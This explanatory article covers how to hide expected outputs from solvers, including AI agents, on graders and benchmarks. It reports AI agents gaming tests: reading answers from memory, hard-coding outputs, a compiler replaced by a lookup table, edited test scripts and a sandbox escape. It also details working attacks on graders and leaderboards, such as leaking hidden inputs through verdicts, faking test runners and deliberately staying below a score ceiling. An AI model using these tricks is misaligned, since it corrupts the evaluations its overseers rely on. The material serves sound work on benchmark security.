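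The wording of the instructions can affect how often a model cheats. A participant in a one-week BlueDot project sprint in December 2025 repeated the experiment on a small scale, and o3 cheated in all ten runs. Clearer rules did not help, but a sentence threatening disqualification cut the number to three. The participant called this remedy brittle, and cheating in three of ten runs would still spoil a benchmark.

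Adams and colleagues told their most cheating-prone model not to use online solutions or copy from the project's history. The model copied less but did not stop. They think the instruction also settles what counts as cheating, so a developer can fairly penalise an agent that ignores it. This matters because the boundary isn't obvious. On one task, their agent studied a published program that solved a similar problem, as a good engineer would.

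### Reviewing what the solver did

Reviewing records afterwards is more useful, and most of the cases in this section were found because somebody inspected agents' actions or suspicious scores. But review can miss cheating, so it doesn't fully replace secrecy. METR compared two methods on the same set of runs by an older model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It inspected unusually high scores, and it had another AI model search the records. Both methods found the same two cheats. The AI reviewer found two more, and inspecting scores found one that the AI reviewer had missed. There may have been others that neither method found.

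Some copying is also hard for a reviewer to spot. The kernels that returned leftover memory contained only an ordinary request for an empty block, so a reviewer would have to know how PyTorch reuses memory to recognise the problem. Adams and colleagues found that AI judges were good at flagging specific kinds of cheating, but such a judge catches only the kinds its designers already know about.

If a developer lowers the reward during training whenever a reviewer detects copying, the model may learn not to copy, or to copy in ways the reviewer misses. METR warns of the second outcome and cites experiments in which strong training pressure produced it. It suggests using the reviewer to find weaknesses and then fixing the scoring code, instead of punishing the model.

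Solvers may keep trying after such a repair, but they gain nothing. In another METR task, built from programming-contest problems, o3 often assumed that the answers were somewhere in its environment and wrote code to read them. METR counted these attempts as cheating, although the environment contained no answers. On Cybench, all 14 models in CAISI's records tried at least once to guess a secret string from clues in the challenge, and none of the guesses was right.

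## Keeping expected outputs where the solver cannot read them

An instructor can keep the expected outputs for the square-root exercise on a server and have students send their code there for grading. Students are then in the same position as o3 on that METR task, where searching for answers gains nothing because there are none to find.

Students who can't read the expected outputs may still be able to work them out from the test inputs. If they know that the inputs are 2, 3, 5, 7 and 10, they can compute the answers with a calculator and put them in a lookup table. The instructor therefore has to hide the inputs too, at least until students have submitted their code.

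Hidden inputs also catch incorrect programs that contain no copied outputs. Suppose a student's `root(x)` starts with `x` as its guess and improves the guess exactly five times, because that was enough to pass every visible case. For a hidden input of 1,000,000, it returns about 31,000 instead of 1,000. Zeng and colleagues describe a similar failure by an agent that had to build a layout engine for web pages. Its engine passed every public test but gave the wrong size to floats, which are boxes that text flows around. The public tests included 2 cases with floats, and the hidden tests had 22.

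### The server-side design

A server-side grader for the exercise could work in five steps:

1. The student uploads `root.py`, and the server accepts only that file.
2. A separate machine or container, which the student cannot log in to, holds the inputs and the expected outputs.
3. The server runs `root.py` under an account that has no right to read the expected outputs, and passes it one input, such as 6.
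4. The program returns its output as a short piece of text, and nothing else crosses back.
5. Another process compares that text with the expected output, 2.449490, and records the verdict.

Leaving out any of these steps gives the solver a way to cheat.

If the server accepts more than the submitted file, it may take in a program that has been altered to fake a passing result. Houlamy and colleagues describe an attack on Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, in which the agent replaces a download utility on its machine. The test set-up later calls that utility, which installs a modified test runner that reports success. SplitBench copies only changed files from the folders meant for the agent's work, so it leaves out the altered utility.

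If the tests are on the solver's own machine, their secrecy depends on file permissions that an agent may be able to override. Reflection, an AI company, had a broader problem with shared environments while training its coding model Beam. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) says that the grader for command-line tasks at first ran in the same environment as the agent. The company found this "generally not robust to reward hacking" and separated the two. For software-engineering tasks, it also grades each submitted change in a separate environment. The report doesn't give cheating rates from before and after the switch, so it doesn't show how much the separation helped.

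Moving the tests elsewhere does not keep them secret if the solver can still read a copy. Reflection made some of its tasks by removing a feature from a working project and asking the agent to rebuild it. The team then searched the project's files for remaining copies of the removed code and tests, and had other agents try to recover anything the search had missed.

If the submitted code has permission to read the expected outputs, it can open them as soon as the grader runs it, as the C program did in the Go task. In October 2026 Harbor, the framework behind Terminal-Bench, added a tool that can run submitted code under a restricted account, but the expected outputs are still in the same container. A wrong permission or a flaw in the operating system would expose them. SplitBench never puts the expected outputs in that container, so even code that takes full control of the container can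 read only the current inputs.

The channel that carries results back also needs limits. Some programming contest submissions have filled the grader's disk, and Houlamy and colleagues found a related flaw in one of their own tasks. The grader reserved memory based on a number the submission reported, so a huge number could exhaust the machine's memory. SplitBench now limits the size and format of every reply, as well as the grader's memory.

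Messages to the solver can also leak answers. For example, the error "expected 2.449490, got 2.5" reveals the expected output. *Avalon-M1* (2026), which describes the training of an AI model, reports that feedback, metadata and error messages exposed correct answers, grading criteria or the names of hidden tests. The developers had to fix these leaks in 60 collections of training tasks. They did so by returning only correctness, a score and counts, though even scores can leak information when a solver can submit many times.

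Finally, if the grader compares outputs inside the submission's process, the submission can find the expected answer in memory, as o3 did. SplitBench compares outputs outside the container and starts a fresh container for each case, or for each group of tests that the original benchmark runs together. In one Terminal-Bench task, the agent has to write a file that works as both a Python program and a C program. The original grader tests both in the same container, so the Python program can replace the compiled C program with one that prints the expected answer.

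### How well the full design holds up

Houlamy and colleagues converted 180 of the 202 tasks in Terminal-Bench and DeepSWE to this design. Most of the others needed something the design does not support, such as a service that keeps running or a speed target. When the original and SplitBench graders judged the same files, they agreed 98.7 per cent of the time. The AI agents that did the conversions also wrote 429 attacks on the grading. The original graders accepted 230 of them, and SplitBench accepted none.

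That comparison favours SplitBench, because no conversion was admitted until it rejected its own attacks. In a harder test, Claude Opus 5.5 tried to pass each task without solving it. It could read all of the grading code but not the hidden data. Of 168 completed attempts, 42 succeeded:

| How the attempt passed | Attempts |
|---|---|
| The task's original tests were too weak | 33 |
| The attacker recalled or looked up answers that were already public | 5 |
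| The submission took over the program that was running it and faked the behaviour | 3 |
| The conversion contained an error | 1 |

The conversion error was a failure of secrecy. In a chess task, a comment in the grading code gave the winning move, and the attacker read it. The weak tests were a bigger problem. One task asks for the number of tokens (units of text) in a dataset, but its test checks only that the right number appears somewhere in the answer file. An attacker passed without reading the expected output by writing a file that listed every number below ten million.

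The attacker made only one attempt per task at each level of knowledge, and its instructions forbade it from trying to escape the container. The results therefore provide little evidence about the security of the container boundary, on which all the secrecy depends. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face's systems, although according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they were mainly trying to understand the scorer, not to steal answer keys.

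### Contests, courses and agent benchmarks

Contest graders come closest to the five-step design and have used much of it for years. Houlamy and colleagues cite Mareš, who surveys attacks on contest graders and recommends sandboxing submissions and connecting them to the trusted parts of the grader through a narrow interface. This is relatively easy in a contest because an entrant submits a single program. A coding agent may submit a whole project, with its own build scripts and settings, and the grader has to decide which of those files to trust.

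Course software often hides the tests from students but not from their code. nbgrader, a tool for grading programming notebooks, lets the instructor mark some tests as hidden. It removes them from the version that students receive and restores them for grading. The restored tests then run in the same session as the student's code, so a `root` function written like o3's could inspect the test that called it and read the expected output. Few first-year students would attempt this, and an instructor who reads the submissions would probably notice, but the same arrangement would be a poor choice for grading an AI agent.

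Many agent benchmarks add the tests only after the agent has stopped. *Tencent WorkBuddy Bench* (2026) introduces its grading material at that point, and Heiner and colleagues copy their grading criteria into the agent's container when its turn ends. The agent can't read material that isn't there yet, but the code it leaves behind may still run beside the tests and could read the expected outputs from them. Heiner and colleagues face less of this risk than most, because their written criteria may contain no single expected output for the code to return.

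Some benchmarks also hide whole tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a benchmark of work in unfamiliar codebases, has published 24 of its 100 tasks and withholds the other 76, which makes it harder for future models to learn them from training data. Its agents work offline, under accounts with limited permissions, and cannot read the project's later history. They know from the instructions that hidden tests will grade their work, so they have good reason to follow the specification from the start.

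### EvilGenie: holding out tests at random

If hidden tests expose cheating, a program that passes the visible tests but fails the hidden ones should usually be the result of cheating. *EvilGenie*, a benchmark by Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, checked this on 154 hard problems from LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming-contest problems. They removed a random 30 per cent of each problem's tests, up to 10, without telling the agent. The agent worked in a folder where it could read and edit the remaining tests and the script that ran them.

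The study compared three ways of detecting cheating: the held-out tests, a check for edits to the test files, and AI judges that read the problem and the submitted code. A person then reviewed the submissions that any of these flagged. The agents were Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini CLI, all running models from 2025.

Out of 462 submissions, 14 passed every visible test but failed at least one held-out test. Human review sorted them as follows:

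| What the submission turned out to be | Number |
|---|---|
| Cheating, such as hard-coded answers | 7 |
| A heuristic that worked only on some inputs | 3 |
| An honest solution that was too slow | 3 |
| An honest solution that missed an unusual case | 1 |

Four of the 14 alarms were therefore false. The honest solutions each failed only one held-out test, so a grader could avoid these alarms by requiring more than one failure, at the risk of missing some cheats.

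The held-out tests also missed roughly half of the cheats, which the paper's percentages imply numbered about 14. Three of the missed cheats failed even the visible tests, because the agent had hard-coded only some of the answers. Such a program gets no credit, but a researcher counting attempts to cheat would overlook it. The remaining four passed all the tests. One was a correct program, but Gemini had edited the test script while working on it. The other three were for problems whose tests were faulty or rejected valid answers.

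Heuristics passed the tests more easily. Six of Claude Code's heuristics passed the visible tests, and three of those also passed the held-out tests. One typical heuristic searched every possibility when the input was small and printed 0 when it was large, because 0 was usually the correct answer.

The AI judges did better. GPT-5 judged the 308 submissions from Codex and Claude Code, 12 of which were cheats. It missed two of the cheats and wrongly flagged three other submissions. On the problems with sound tests, it missed none and wrongly flagged one. Gabor and colleagues conclude that held-out tests added little to what the judges had already found.

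The comparison somewhat favours the judges because people reviewed mainly what a detector had flagged, so a cheat that every detector missed would normally count as honest. Contest programs are also short and easy to review, and Zhong and colleagues found AI judges much less reliable on the larger projects in SWE-bench.

On problems with sound tests, no wrong program that hard-coded its answers passed the held-out tests. The held-out tests were a weak way to find out what the agent had tried to do, but they stopped it from gaining credit for memorised answers, which is what matters to an instructor who only wants fair marks.

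### SpecBench: combining features in the hidden tests

In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) found much larger differences between visible and hidden results. Their 30 tasks ask an agent to build a complete program from a written specification. The reference implementations range from a 1,500-line JSON parser to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests check one feature at a time, and the hidden tests combine features. For a database, the visible tests might check joining two tables and grouping rows separately, while a hidden test asks for both in a single query, which the specification also requires.

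The measure is the visible pass rate minus the hidden pass rate:

Δ = s_visible − s_hidden

One agent's database passed all of the visible tests but only 35 per cent of the hidden ones, a gap of 65 percentage points. The agent had written separate code for each command, and the code for grouping could not find columns that a join had brought in. Claude Code's average gap was between 43 and 48 points, depending on the method used to search for better versions of its programs.

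The largest gaps grew with program size. The 90th-percentile gap (the value that only one run in ten exceeds) rose by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the length of the reference implementation. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000. Size still leaves most of the variation unexplained (R² = 0.21). Zhao and colleagues suggest that as a program grows, the number of ways its parts can interact increases much faster than the number of single-feature tests.

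The clearest cheat came from Codex, which was asked to build a C compiler and instead submitted a 2,900-line table. Codex had run the visible test programs through GCC, an existing compiler, and stored what they printed. The submission recognised each test program and produced the stored output. It passed 97 per cent of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Hiding only the expected outputs would not have prevented this, since Codex had generated them from the test programs.

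An earlier version from the same run was a real compiler that passed 53 per cent of the visible tests and 43 per cent of the hidden ones. The search program chose the table because it selected on visible scores alone. Hidden tests can reveal such a mistake afterwards, but they did not prevent the search from making it.

Zhao and colleagues call the whole gap "reward hacking", which is too broad. They found that deliberate cheats were rare, and they say the database agent was not cheating on purpose. Most large gaps came from unfinished or badly joined programs. They also tested a C compiler that Claude had written for a different project under human supervision. It passed 97.8 per cent of the visible tests and 83.3 per cent of the hidden ones, mainly because it accepted invalid programs. Its developers had used a large public test suite that contained only valid programs. A program that fails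 every test has a gap of zero, so a small gap does not prove good work.

### Why the two results differ

*EvilGenie* drew its hidden tests at random from the same collection as the visible ones, so a shortcut that worked on most of the visible tests had a good chance of passing the hidden ones too. The paper attributes this partly to gaps in LiveCodeBench's own tests. *SpecBench* wrote hidden tests that exercised the program differently from the visible ones. In the square-root exercise, *EvilGenie*'s approach would add 6 and 11 to the inputs, while *SpecBench*'s would call `root` from a program that solves quadratic equations, which might pass it 0 or 0.0001.

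The programs also differ, since a contest solution is usually short and does one thing, which leaves few features to combine. And the two papers measure different things. *EvilGenie* examines whether a failed hidden test identifies a cheat, while *SpecBench* measures how far the visible score overstates the quality of the program. A hidden test can be poor at identifying cheats and still be good at measuring that overstatement.

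An instructor might respond by publishing tests that combine features for students to practise on. Zhao and colleagues tried this with agents. The gap on one database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler grew by 25 points. More visible tests helped when the agent could do the work and lacked only the feedback.

A solver that received feedback from the hidden tests could start fitting its program to those too. *VibeTraining-Bench* (2026), in which one AI agent repeatedly improves another, therefore uses two sets of tasks. The improving agent may request scores on a validation set as it works. After it chooses its final version, a separate grading service runs the test set once and returns nothing the agent could use to make further changes.

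## How returned scores reveal hidden expected outputs

The test service in *VibeTraining-Bench* runs after the agents have finished, so it doesn't need to return anything useful to them. Most graders have to report something while the solver is still working. A student who uploads `root.py` expects at least a pass or a fail. That verdict depends on the hidden tests, so the student can learn something about them from it even if no file or error message leaks.

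A verdict with two possible values reveals at most one bit about the hidden expected outputs, which is enough to answer one yes/no question. If a grader can return *v* different verdicts, then *k* submissions reveal at most *k* log₂ *v* bits. Solvers who submit code can get close to this limit because their code receives the hidden inputs.

### Signalling a hidden input through the verdict

Suppose one hidden input in the square-root exercise is 1,000,000, and the student's program is correct but too slow to finish in time. The student doesn't know the input. The grader reports a separate verdict for each test and distinguishes a crash from a wrong answer, as many contest systems do. The student submits this:

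```python
i = 0

def root(x):
    if (x >> i) & 1:
        raise RuntimeError
    return 0
```

The expression `(x >> i) & 1` gives binary digit `i` of `x`, counting from 0 at the right. The submission crashes if that digit is 1 and returns a wrong answer if it is 0. The student resubmits with `i` set to each value from 1 to 19. Every whole number below 1,048,576 fits in 20 binary digits, so 20 submissions identify the input. For 1,000,000, which is 11110100001001000000 in binary, the student sees seven crashes and 13 wrong answers. The same 20 submissions also reveal the inputs of any other hidden tests.

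The student then runs the slow program at home. If it counts up from 0 in steps of 0.00001 until the square of its guess reaches `x`, it needs 100 million steps when `x` is 1,000,000. That may exceed the grader's time limit, but at home the student only has to wait a little while. The program arrives at 1,000, and the student adds a line to `root.py` that returns 1,000 for that input. The submission now passes a test that the instructor wrote to catch slow programs.

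More detailed verdicts reduce the number of submissions needed. If the grader reports timeouts separately, each submission has three possible results and 13 submissions are enough. If it reports the running time, the program can pause for a time that encodes part of the input. A grader that allows ten seconds and reports time to the nearest hundredth gives about 1,000 distinguishable results, or ten bits, so two submissions might be enough.

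The instructor can report every kind of failure as a plain "fail". A program that can't pass a test then gets the same verdict whatever it does, so it can't use that verdict to signal anything about the test. But if the tests share a container, the program can save the test's input to disk, then signal information about it by deliberately failing a later test that it could pass. Starting a fresh container for each test, as SplitBench does, prevents this.

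Long inputs are harder to extract, since a file of a million numbers would take millions of submissions. But the solver doesn't always need the whole input. If the expected output is only "yes" or "no", a program that always prints "yes" reveals every answer in one submission, provided the grader reports each test separately. The solver then needs only enough information about each input to tell the tests apart, such as its length.

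In *Autograder Lab*, an exercise from a university course on teaching programming classes, participants try to get a perfect score by attacking the grader. They must write a function `foo` that takes a string and returns an integer, without being told what it should compute. The grader hides the inputs but lists which tests passed and failed. For the first failed test, it also prints the expected output and the submission's actual output.

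A participant can expose hidden expected outputs by having `foo` return the string it receives as input. Python allows this because it doesn't enforce the declared return type. The grader then prints that string beside the expected output. The participant adds the pair to a lookup table and resubmits to see the next failed test. Ten tests take about eleven submissions, far fewer than signalling one bit at a time would take.

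### Guessing hidden labels from the score

Entrants in data competitions often submit a list of answers instead of code. Suppose the organisers hold hidden yes/no labels and return the share that each submission gets right. A contestant can raise this score without looking at the data, using an attack described in *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (Zheng, 2015). The contestant submits random lists of answers and inverts any list that scores below half, swapping every yes and no. The final submission takes the majority answer across these lists for each label.

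The expected score follows from the normal approximation to coin tosses:

1. A random list gets *n*/2 labels right on average, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. Its score is therefore about ½ + *Z*/(2√*n*), where *Z* is a standard normal variable.
2. Inverting the low-scoring lists replaces *Z* with its absolute value, which averages √(2/π). Each list in the vote is then right about any given label with probability ½ + 1/√(2π*n*). For *n* = 1,000 this is 51.3 per cent.
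3. The number of correct votes on a label averages *k*/2 + *k*/√(2π*n*), with a standard deviation of about √*k*/2. The average is thus √(2*k*/(π*n*)) standard deviations above the *k*/2 needed for a majority.

The expected accuracy of the final submission is therefore

accuracy ≈ Φ(√(2*k*/(π*n*)))

where Φ(*z*) is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable is below *z*. With 1,000 labels and 250 submissions, *z* is 0.40 and the accuracy about 65 per cent. With 1,000 submissions the formula gives 79 per cent, and in Zheng's simulation the score climbed to about 80.

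The contestant could instead flip one answer at a time and watch whether the score rises or falls. This reveals every label after about 1,000 submissions, but after 250 the contestant would know only 250 labels and guess the other 750, for an accuracy of 62.5 per cent. The random-guess attack also needs only a rough score, while flipping depends on seeing changes of 0.001, most of which would disappear if the organisers rounded to two decimals.

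In *The Ladder*, Blum and Hardt (2015) introduced a slightly weaker version that discards the low-scoring lists instead of inverting them. They proved that its gain over guessing is at least on the order of √(*k*/*n*), and that it works as long as the returned scores are accurate to within 1/√*n*. They also simulated a competition with 12,000 labels, 4,000 of which determined the public scores. The attack's accuracy rose steadily on those 4,000 but stayed at about half on the other 8,000.

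The attack works best on yes/no labels. Feldman, Frostig and Hardt (2019) proved in *The advantages of multiple classes for reducing overfitting from test set reuse* that the number of submissions needed for a given gain grows at least in proportion to the number of possible labels. They also attacked ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark with 1,000 labels and 50,000 test images. Their best attack started from a good model, chose mainly between its two most likely labels, and gained about 3 per cent with 5,000 submissions. Random guessing would fail against expected outputs like 2.449490, so signalling is the greater risk for an instructor.

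### Reading labels from a log-loss score

Some competitions ask for probabilities and score them by *log-loss*. For each item, the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the contestant gave to the correct label, and the score is the average penalty. This score reveals much more than a count of correct answers, because the contestant can choose probabilities so that every possible combination of correct labels would produce a different score.

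*Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) shows how a score can reveal hidden labels, using an example with two items and three possible labels. The contestant chooses probabilities so that the penalties for the three labels are 2, 1 and about 0.70 on the first item, and 8, 4 and about 0.02 on the second. The score is the average penalty, so a score of 3 means the two penalties add up to 6. Only 2 + 4 gives that total, so the first item has the first label and the second item has the second.

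Whitehill tried the method in a 2017 competition on Kaggle, a site that hosts data competitions. The task was to sort cervical scans into three categories, and contestants could check their scores on 512 test images up to five times a day. He tested up to six images at a time, choosing probabilities that gave each of the 729 possible label combinations a distinguishable score. After 98 rounds he had all 512 labels and a perfect score, without training a model. He ranked fourth of 848 in the first stage, tied with others.

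Kaggle used that stage mainly to show contestants how they were doing. The final ranking used a larger set of images. Whitehill had submitted equal probabilities for the 75 per cent whose labels he hadn't extracted, and he fell to 225th place.

### The Ladder

Blum and Hardt proposed a leaderboard that returns less information. For each contestant, the Ladder displays the lowest error rate so far. It has a fixed step η, for example 0.01, and handles a new submission like this:

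1. It computes the submission's error rate on the hidden labels.
2. If this rate is lower than the displayed one by more than η, it rounds the new rate to the nearest multiple of η and displays it.
3. Otherwise, it leaves the displayed rate unchanged.

A contestant who submits random guesses sees the same score almost every time, and so can't tell which guesses were slightly more than half right and which were slightly less.

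The guarantee limits the gap between the displayed error rate and the true error rate of the contestant's best submission, meaning its rate on unlimited new data from the same source. For a suitable η, this gap is, with high probability, at most of the order of (log(*kn*)/*n*)^(1/3), however the contestant chooses the *k* submissions. On an ordinary leaderboard, the random-guess attack produces a gap of the order of √(*k*/*n*). Going from 10 submissions to 1,000 multiplies the second expression by 10, but with 4,000 labels it multiplies the first by only about 1.13.

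The proof bounds what a contestant can learn about the labels from the displayed error rate. That rate can improve at most about 1/η times, so a short list of when it improved and to what value contains everything the contestant has learned. There are relatively few such lists, and each leads a given contestant to one particular next submission. With enough labels, the measured error rate is unlikely to be far from the true rate for any of these submissions.

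The Ladder can need many labels. Zheng's rule of thumb, which leaves out logarithmic factors, is 1,000 labels for a precision of 0.1 and a million for 0.01. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) reports that the Ladder can overfit severely when the sample is small. In *Climbing a shaky ladder*, Hardt (2017) reduced the error from the order of *n*^(−1/3) to *n*^(−0.4) by adding randomness. Blum and Hardt proved in their original paper that no method can do better than the order of √(log *k*/*n*).

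Because η is hard to choose in advance, they also offered a version that sets the required improvement automatically, using the standard error of the difference between the new submission and the previous best. Zheng's way around it is to swap one yes and one no in each submission. If both answers were wrong before, the error rate falls by 2/*n*. The two submissions differ on only two labels, so the standard error is only about 1.4/*n* and the improvement counts.

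The guarantee also holds only if each contestant has one account. Someone who opens a new account for every submission gets a fresh score each time, as on an ordinary leaderboard. Zheng describes an attack that works even when a leaderboard shows ranks but no scores. The contestant alternates between two accounts, changing one answer at a time. Each improvement lifts one account above the other, so the contestant can tell from the ranks which changes were right.

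### What less feedback costs honest solvers

Under the Ladder, honest contestants can't see improvements smaller than η. In *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) tested how much this matters for AI agents that develop machine-learning models. On eight datasets, they compared agents that received full scores with agents that learned only whether each model beat the previous best. The second group did as well as the first or slightly better on data they had never been scored on. Bertran and colleagues suggest that useful changes are often large enough to show up without a precise score.

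The result may not carry over to a programming course. Those agents could use training data to find their mistakes, whereas a student who fails a hidden test may have no other clue. The last part of *Autograder Lab* describes a hypothetical teaching assistant who reports only the names of passed and failed tests. Students post a flood of questions on the course forum, and the assistant spends tens of hours a week writing hints about what each test checks.

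Submission limits slow attacks. At five submissions a day, Whitehill's 98 rounds take 20 days and the 250 random guesses take 50. Both would take too long for a one-week homework assignment, but competitions often run for months. In a Kaggle competition on detecting Higgs bosons, one leading contestant had a program resubmit his work five times a day with slightly altered settings, according to *Towards impactful challenges* (2023). He finished first on the public leaderboard but seventh in the final ranking. *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020) puts him eighth in the final ranking and attributes a sharp peak in his public score to this tuning.

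Strict submission limits also leave fewer chances to fix mistakes honestly. When Zhong and colleagues let agents resubmit after a failure, the average pass rate on the solvable SWE-bench tasks rose from 80 to 83 per cent, and cheating on one version of the impossible tasks rose from 33 to 38 per cent.

Rounding scores helps only if it is coarse. The random-guess attack tolerates errors up to about 1/√*n*, which is 3.2 percentage points for 1,000 labels. When Blum and Hardt wrote, Kaggle rounded to five decimals, which is too fine to affect the attack in practice. Rounding to the nearest 5 points would make the attack harder, but would also hide most of honest contestants' progress.

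### The private leaderboard

A *private leaderboard* ranks submissions on hidden data, and the organisers withhold its scores until submissions close. Kaggle competitions typically have both a public and a private leaderboard, and *Kaggle Chronicles* (2025) explains that the split is meant to limit overfitting to the public data. In the photo-quality competition that Blum and Hardt studied, the public scores came from 3,600 test items and the private scores from 8,400.

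Whitehill recommends ranking contestants only on a private set of examples whose scores they have never received. This is the strongest of the defences against label guessing, because no submission can depend on scores that nobody has seen. The random-guess attack therefore gets about half the private labels right, however high its public score. The organisers must score the private set only once, after the contestants have chosen their final submissions. If they reuse the set in the next competition, contestants can use its earlier scores as feedback.

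The split also uses up data, and it leaves honest contestants choosing a final submission by a noisy public score. *A Verifiable Search Is Not a Learnable Chain-of-Thought* (2026) includes one Kaggle competitor's record, in which the submission with the best public score, 0.856, scored only 0.832 on the private data. The submission with the best private score, 0.860, had a public score of 0.844, so choosing by public score would have meant discarding it.

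### Evidence from recent benchmarks

Repeated submission seems to do less damage in ordinary use than in these attacks. *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, by Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, compared public and final results in more than 100 Kaggle competitions. Allouah and Duchi summarise the outcome as little evidence of severe overfitting. Bertran and colleagues found the same with AI agents. Some agents received full scores for several hundred rounds, yet their results on the scored data stayed close to their results on held-out data.

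Deliberate attacks succeed more often when a benchmark returns several scores at once. In *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, Allouah and Duchi (2026) attacked saved results from four language-model benchmarks, each covering five to ten tasks or other criteria. Each submission picked one of two existing models at random to answer each question, and a majority vote then combined these choices. When the leaderboard returned a score only if it set a new overall record, much like the Ladder, in 48.5 per cent of trials the attacker reached first place on the reused questions without deserving it on held-out ones. That rate rose to 95.2 per cent when the leaderboard instead returned the separate task scores of any submission that no earlier one had matched or beaten on every task.

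The attacks used 2,048 submissions on one benchmark and 32,768 on the others, far more than most organisers would allow. Allouah and Duchi do not establish how often ordinary development runs into the problem. In their theory, extra scores matter because having several criteria creates many ways to be best, so many more submissions receive new feedback.

The organisers of ARC-AGI, a benchmark of visual puzzles, changed their design because of this risk. Four competitions between 2020 and 2024 used the same 100 hidden tasks for interim scores. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) estimates that participants received about 10,000 scores on these tasks, but does not measure how much overfitting resulted. *ARC Prize 2024* (2024) proposes a larger set of tasks for interim scores and a separate set for the final ranking.

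Developers can gain from repeated attempts even if they learn nothing from the scores. Chatbot Arena ranks language models by users' votes and has no expected outputs. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that the site let a few companies test several versions of a model privately and publish only their preferred version's result. In a simulation, testing ten versions raised the best score by about 100 points. Part of this gain is luck, since the highest of ten noisy scores is usually too high.

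### CapBencher

A high score on an ordinary benchmark may mean that a model is good or that it has overfitted. *CapBencher*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, makes the difference visible by limiting the score an honest solver can expect. The benchmark's designers rewrite each question to have several correct answers, then accept only one, chosen at random.

For example, a question could ask for the square root of 6 plus either 1 or 2, at the solver's choice. Both 3.449490 and 4.449490 are correct, but the benchmark accepts only one, chosen at random. A perfect solver can't determine which, so it should match about half of the accepted answers. On 1,000 such questions, its score would have a standard deviation of about 1.6 percentage points. A solver that scored 65 per cent would be more than nine standard deviations above 50 per cent and must have obtained information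 about the random choices. The random-guess attack would produce such a score after 250 submissions.

Because the accepted answer doesn't fully disclose the original one, the designers can publish it and let anyone run the benchmark. A model that later trains on the published answers will match too many of them and be flagged. *CapBencher* reports that the method detected overfitting accurately across various benchmarks and models, and that it preserves the benchmark's ranking of models.

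A score ceiling is less useful for detecting leaked answers when the model is weak. A model that can answer 60 per cent of the questions should score about 30 per cent under a ceiling of 50. It could gain nearly 20 points from leaked answers before anyone had grounds for suspicion. A developer who knows the ceiling can also stay below it by deliberately getting some questions wrong.

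## Publishing a hash in place of the answer

Submission limits and coarse scores work only when a server keeps the expected output from the solver. An instructor can do without a server by putting a hash of the correct answer in the test file. Students can then check their work offline as often as they like, but they can't read the answer in the file.

In *Writing a semi-public test?*, a post on the forum of Otter-Grader, a tool for grading programming notebooks, an instructor describes a question that lists 11 statements and asks students to put the correct ones in an array. Otter shows students the code of a failed test line by line, which would reveal any answer written in it, so the instructor compared hashes instead. The only respondent approved, because students can open the public test files anyway and the respondent could think of no other way to include the answer without revealing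 it.

### How the check works

For the question with 11 statements, a hashed check could work like this:

1. The instructor puts the correct answer in a fixed form. Here it can be a string of 11 digits, with 1 for each correct statement and 0 for each incorrect one, such as `01001100010`.
2. The instructor adds a *salt*, a known value that goes into the hash along with the answer, such as `hw3-q5`.
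3. The instructor hashes the combined string and pastes the digest into the test file, next to the salt.
4. When a student runs the test, it converts the student's answer to the same form, adds the same salt, hashes the result and compares the two digests.

The fixed form is necessary because changing a single character changes the whole digest. If the test hashed the array directly, a student who listed statements 5 and 2 would fail if the instructor had listed 2 and 5. The file *project euler problems* collects puzzles from Project Euler, a mathematics and programming site, with their hashed solutions. It gives readers the command `echo -n 'myanswer' | md5sum` for checking an answer. Without `-n`, the command adds an invisible line break and every correct answer fails. Tidying the text does not solve the problem of answers that may legitimately differ a little, such as computed square roots.

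Instructors used to write these checks by hand. Iranpour's *New Feature*, a post from the statistics department at the University of British Columbia, describes hashing the correct solution, pasting the hash into the notebook and writing code to compare it with the hash of the student's answer. The department built a tool to automate this, and nbgrader later adopted it. nbgrader's *Advanced topics* explains that the instructor marks an expression such as `foo(3)` for a hashed test. nbgrader then evaluates the expression on the instructor's solution, converts the result to text, adds a salt and hashes it with SHA-1, an older hash function.

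nbgrader also tests the type of the result. If a whole number is expected, the failure message asks students to make sure their value is an ordinary Python `int`. This saves honest students from failing over a technicality, but it also discloses in plain text that the answer is a whole number.

### Hashmarks

*Hashmarks* (Bricman, 2023) proposes a way to test whether language models have knowledge that would help with bioterrorism or cyberwarfare. A hashmark is a benchmark with readable questions and hashed answers, which anyone can run on their own model. An ordinary benchmark on these subjects would publish dangerous questions with their correct answers. Developers could instead have their models tested in private, but Bricman worries that making this mandatory would stifle development and erode trust.

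In this protocol, even the organiser, whom Bricman calls the auditor, receives only digests:

1. Several experts write questions and answers. They hash each answer, using the question as the salt, and send the questions and digests to the auditor.
2. The auditor sends each expert the other experts' questions without the digests. The experts answer those they are confident about, hash their answers in the same way and return the digests.
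3. The auditor discards every question that too few experts answered or on which their digests disagree.
4. The auditor publishes the remaining questions and digests.

The third step lets the auditor check the quality of answers it cannot read. It works only if experts who agree also write their answers identically, so Bricman wants answers to be "obscure, yet unambiguous". One suggestion is to ask for a chemical's SMILES string, which describes a molecule's structure as text. But a molecule can have several valid SMILES strings, such as `CCO` and `OCC` for ethanol. Two experts who agreed on the molecule could therefore produce different digests, and the auditor would discard a good question. To prevent this, the question would have to specify which program puts the string in standard form.

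It is hard to make an answer both obscure and unambiguous. Unambiguous answers often come from a standard list, such as the names of common chemicals, and an attacker can hash every entry on the list. Bricman's main defence is a deliberately slow hash function, Argon2id, which programmers use to store passwords. With 128 rounds and 100 mebibytes of memory, it computes about one hash a minute on one core of a consumer processor, so hashing a list of 10,000 chemicals would take about a week. Because each guess needs so much memory, running many at once on specialised chips is expensive.

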